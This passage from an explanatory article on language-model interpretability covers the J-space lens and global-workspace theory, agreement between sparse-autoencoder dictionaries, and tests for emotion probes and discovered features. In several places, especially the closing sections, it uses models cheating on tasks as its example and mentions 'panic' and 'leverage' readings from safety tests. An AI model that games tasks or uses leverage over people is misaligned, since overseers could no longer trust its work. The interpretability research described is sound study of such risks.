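*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*.

They combined *J* with the weights that turn the model's final activations into token scores, which gave them one direction for every token in the vocabulary. They called the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

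Gurnee and colleagues started with the theory and then found the structure. They took five properties from research on conscious access: people can report the information, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it and use it for many tasks, and only a little of what the brain processes is available in these ways. They searched for representations with the first property and then found that these had the other four. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, say that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told them the team had looked for reportable representations and discovered that they were available to the rest of the network.

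In one experiment with a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. The J-space accounted for less than 10% of the variance in any layer, and removing its most active contents mainly impaired tasks that needed flexible reasoning.

Some of the agreement with the theory could come from the method. The lens selects directions that affect many later outputs on average, so we might expect many parts of the model to use them. Researchers could measure this by comparing the J-space with other directions that have an equally strong average effect on outputs. The Spanish experiment is stronger evidence, because the lens's definition does not guarantee that the model will keep writing in the original language.

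Like the emotion study, the lens starts with a list of words that serve as names, but its list is the model's whole vocabulary and nobody has to label examples. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the basic form of the lens cannot find a concept that takes more than one token to express. In safety tests, the lens returned words such as "panic" and "leverage". A reading of "panic" means that the activation tends to make that word more likely. It does not establish whether the activation also plays the role that panic plays in people.

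Comparing the model with people led to tests it could fail. In the human brain, information enters the workspace abruptly and people can hold only three or four items at once, whereas the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts. After Dehaene and Naccache raised these points, Anthropic's researchers found that the model's later layers settled quickly on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence, and that the 25 concepts amounted to about six coherent ideas. But the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity that are largely absent from Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has the full architecture the theory describes.

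### A stable core of common features

Some of the instability depends on choices researchers can change. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than those limited to the *K* most active features. Earlier studies of GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries with a penalty, had found more than 90% of features in common. Longer training also increased the overlap. Another approach is to train two dictionaries together to learn matching features, but a match is then weaker evidence. A method can also be consistently wrong. PCA normally returns the same axes from the same data, but two axes at right angles could not match the three patterns 120 degrees apart.

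Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer a more ambitious reply. (Peng also led the position paper that recommends sparse autoencoders for finding unknown concepts.) They assume that a model builds every representation from a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, using only a few at a time. If so, a dictionary that is too small should recover the most common atoms first. Rank the atoms by how often they occur, and let *p*ᵢ be the frequency of atom *i*. Under further assumptions about the data, the researchers prove that a well-trained dictionary of size *m* recovers atom *i* if

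*p*ᵢ ≥ *C*(*p*ₘ₊₁ + *p*ₘ₊₂ + …),

where *C* is a constant and the sum covers all the atoms too rare to be among the first *m*. Different dictionaries should then share a core of common features and disagree about rare ones.

To test this, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

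The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting will return when the dictionary becomes large enough. The table shows the share of examples with each two-letter beginning that activated the feature for words beginning with "a" in one of the models.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

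In the middle row, narrower features had taken over most of the examples. However, the larger dictionary was also allowed more active features per text, and the dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries the same number. This supports the explanation that absorption results from too strict a limit on active features, and it gives researchers a practical way to reduce it.

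These results make it hard to dismiss features in general as accidents of training. They are weaker evidence about any particular feature in a large dictionary. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. The tests changed the dictionary's size and training text along with its starting point, so they do not directly repeat Paulo and Belrose's experiment. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have also yet to test the internal layers of a chat model. The largest dictionaries for the two embedding models had about 11,000 features in common, but shared features could come from the text, since both models learned from human language.

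### Usefulness without uniqueness

Paulo and Belrose draw a different lesson from instability. They regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, with no claim to be the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view of explanations in general, judging them by whether they help people to predict and control a system. It measures an explanation *e* by its average error over the questions that researchers want to answer:

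*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(true answer, answer given by *e*),

where *D* is the size of the error. Several explanations may have equally small errors, in which case researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

On this view, a feature that appears in one dictionary out of nine could still be useful if it reliably predicted when a model would cheat. But usefulness can't show that a list is complete or that a division is the right one. Claims that a model has no representation of deception, or that it has exactly five values, therefore depend on whether other dictionaries give the same answer.

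### Standards for imported and discovered categories

Most of the tests in this debate apply to an emotion probe as well as to an unlabelled feature, though the details differ.

| Requirement | An imported category, such as "desperate" | A discovered feature |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Rebuild the direction from new stories by another writer, with a different list of emotions | Train again with new seeds, text and dictionary sizes |
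| Prediction on new data | Test whether its activity predicts cheating on tasks that played no part in building it | Choose the feature on some tasks and test it on others |
| Causal effect | Steer with it and with other directions at the same strength | The same |
| Advantage over a simpler description | Compare it with word counts and a scale from unpleasant to pleasant | Compare it with word counts and features from untrained models |

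Replication is easy to overlook for imported categories because averaging uses no random seed, so repeating the calculation on the same stories gives the same "desperate" direction. Getting the same result confirms only the arithmetic, since the direction could still depend on how Claude wrote the stories or on which other emotions were in the average.

Prediction on new data is especially important for discovered features, because the best of 131,072 candidates will look impressive on the tasks researchers used to choose it. Imported categories have the same problem on a smaller scale if someone tries 171 emotions and reports only the one that worked.

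When researchers test a feature's causal effect, a failed intervention can be as misleading as a successful one. Networks often have several routes to the same behaviour, so suppressing a feature may change nothing because another route takes over. Researchers can reduce this risk by suppressing likely alternative routes along with the feature, and by predicting which behaviours should change and which should not.

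A simpler description can reproduce a surprising amount. Counting words was almost as good as the best method at detecting concepts in AxBench, and static word vectors recovered part of the emotion result. The added value of a category is

*L*(simple description) − *L*(simple description plus the category),

measured on new data. If counting words such as "deadline" and "impossible" predicted cheating just as well without the "desperate" reading or the unlabelled feature, researchers would have no reason to use either one for that prediction.
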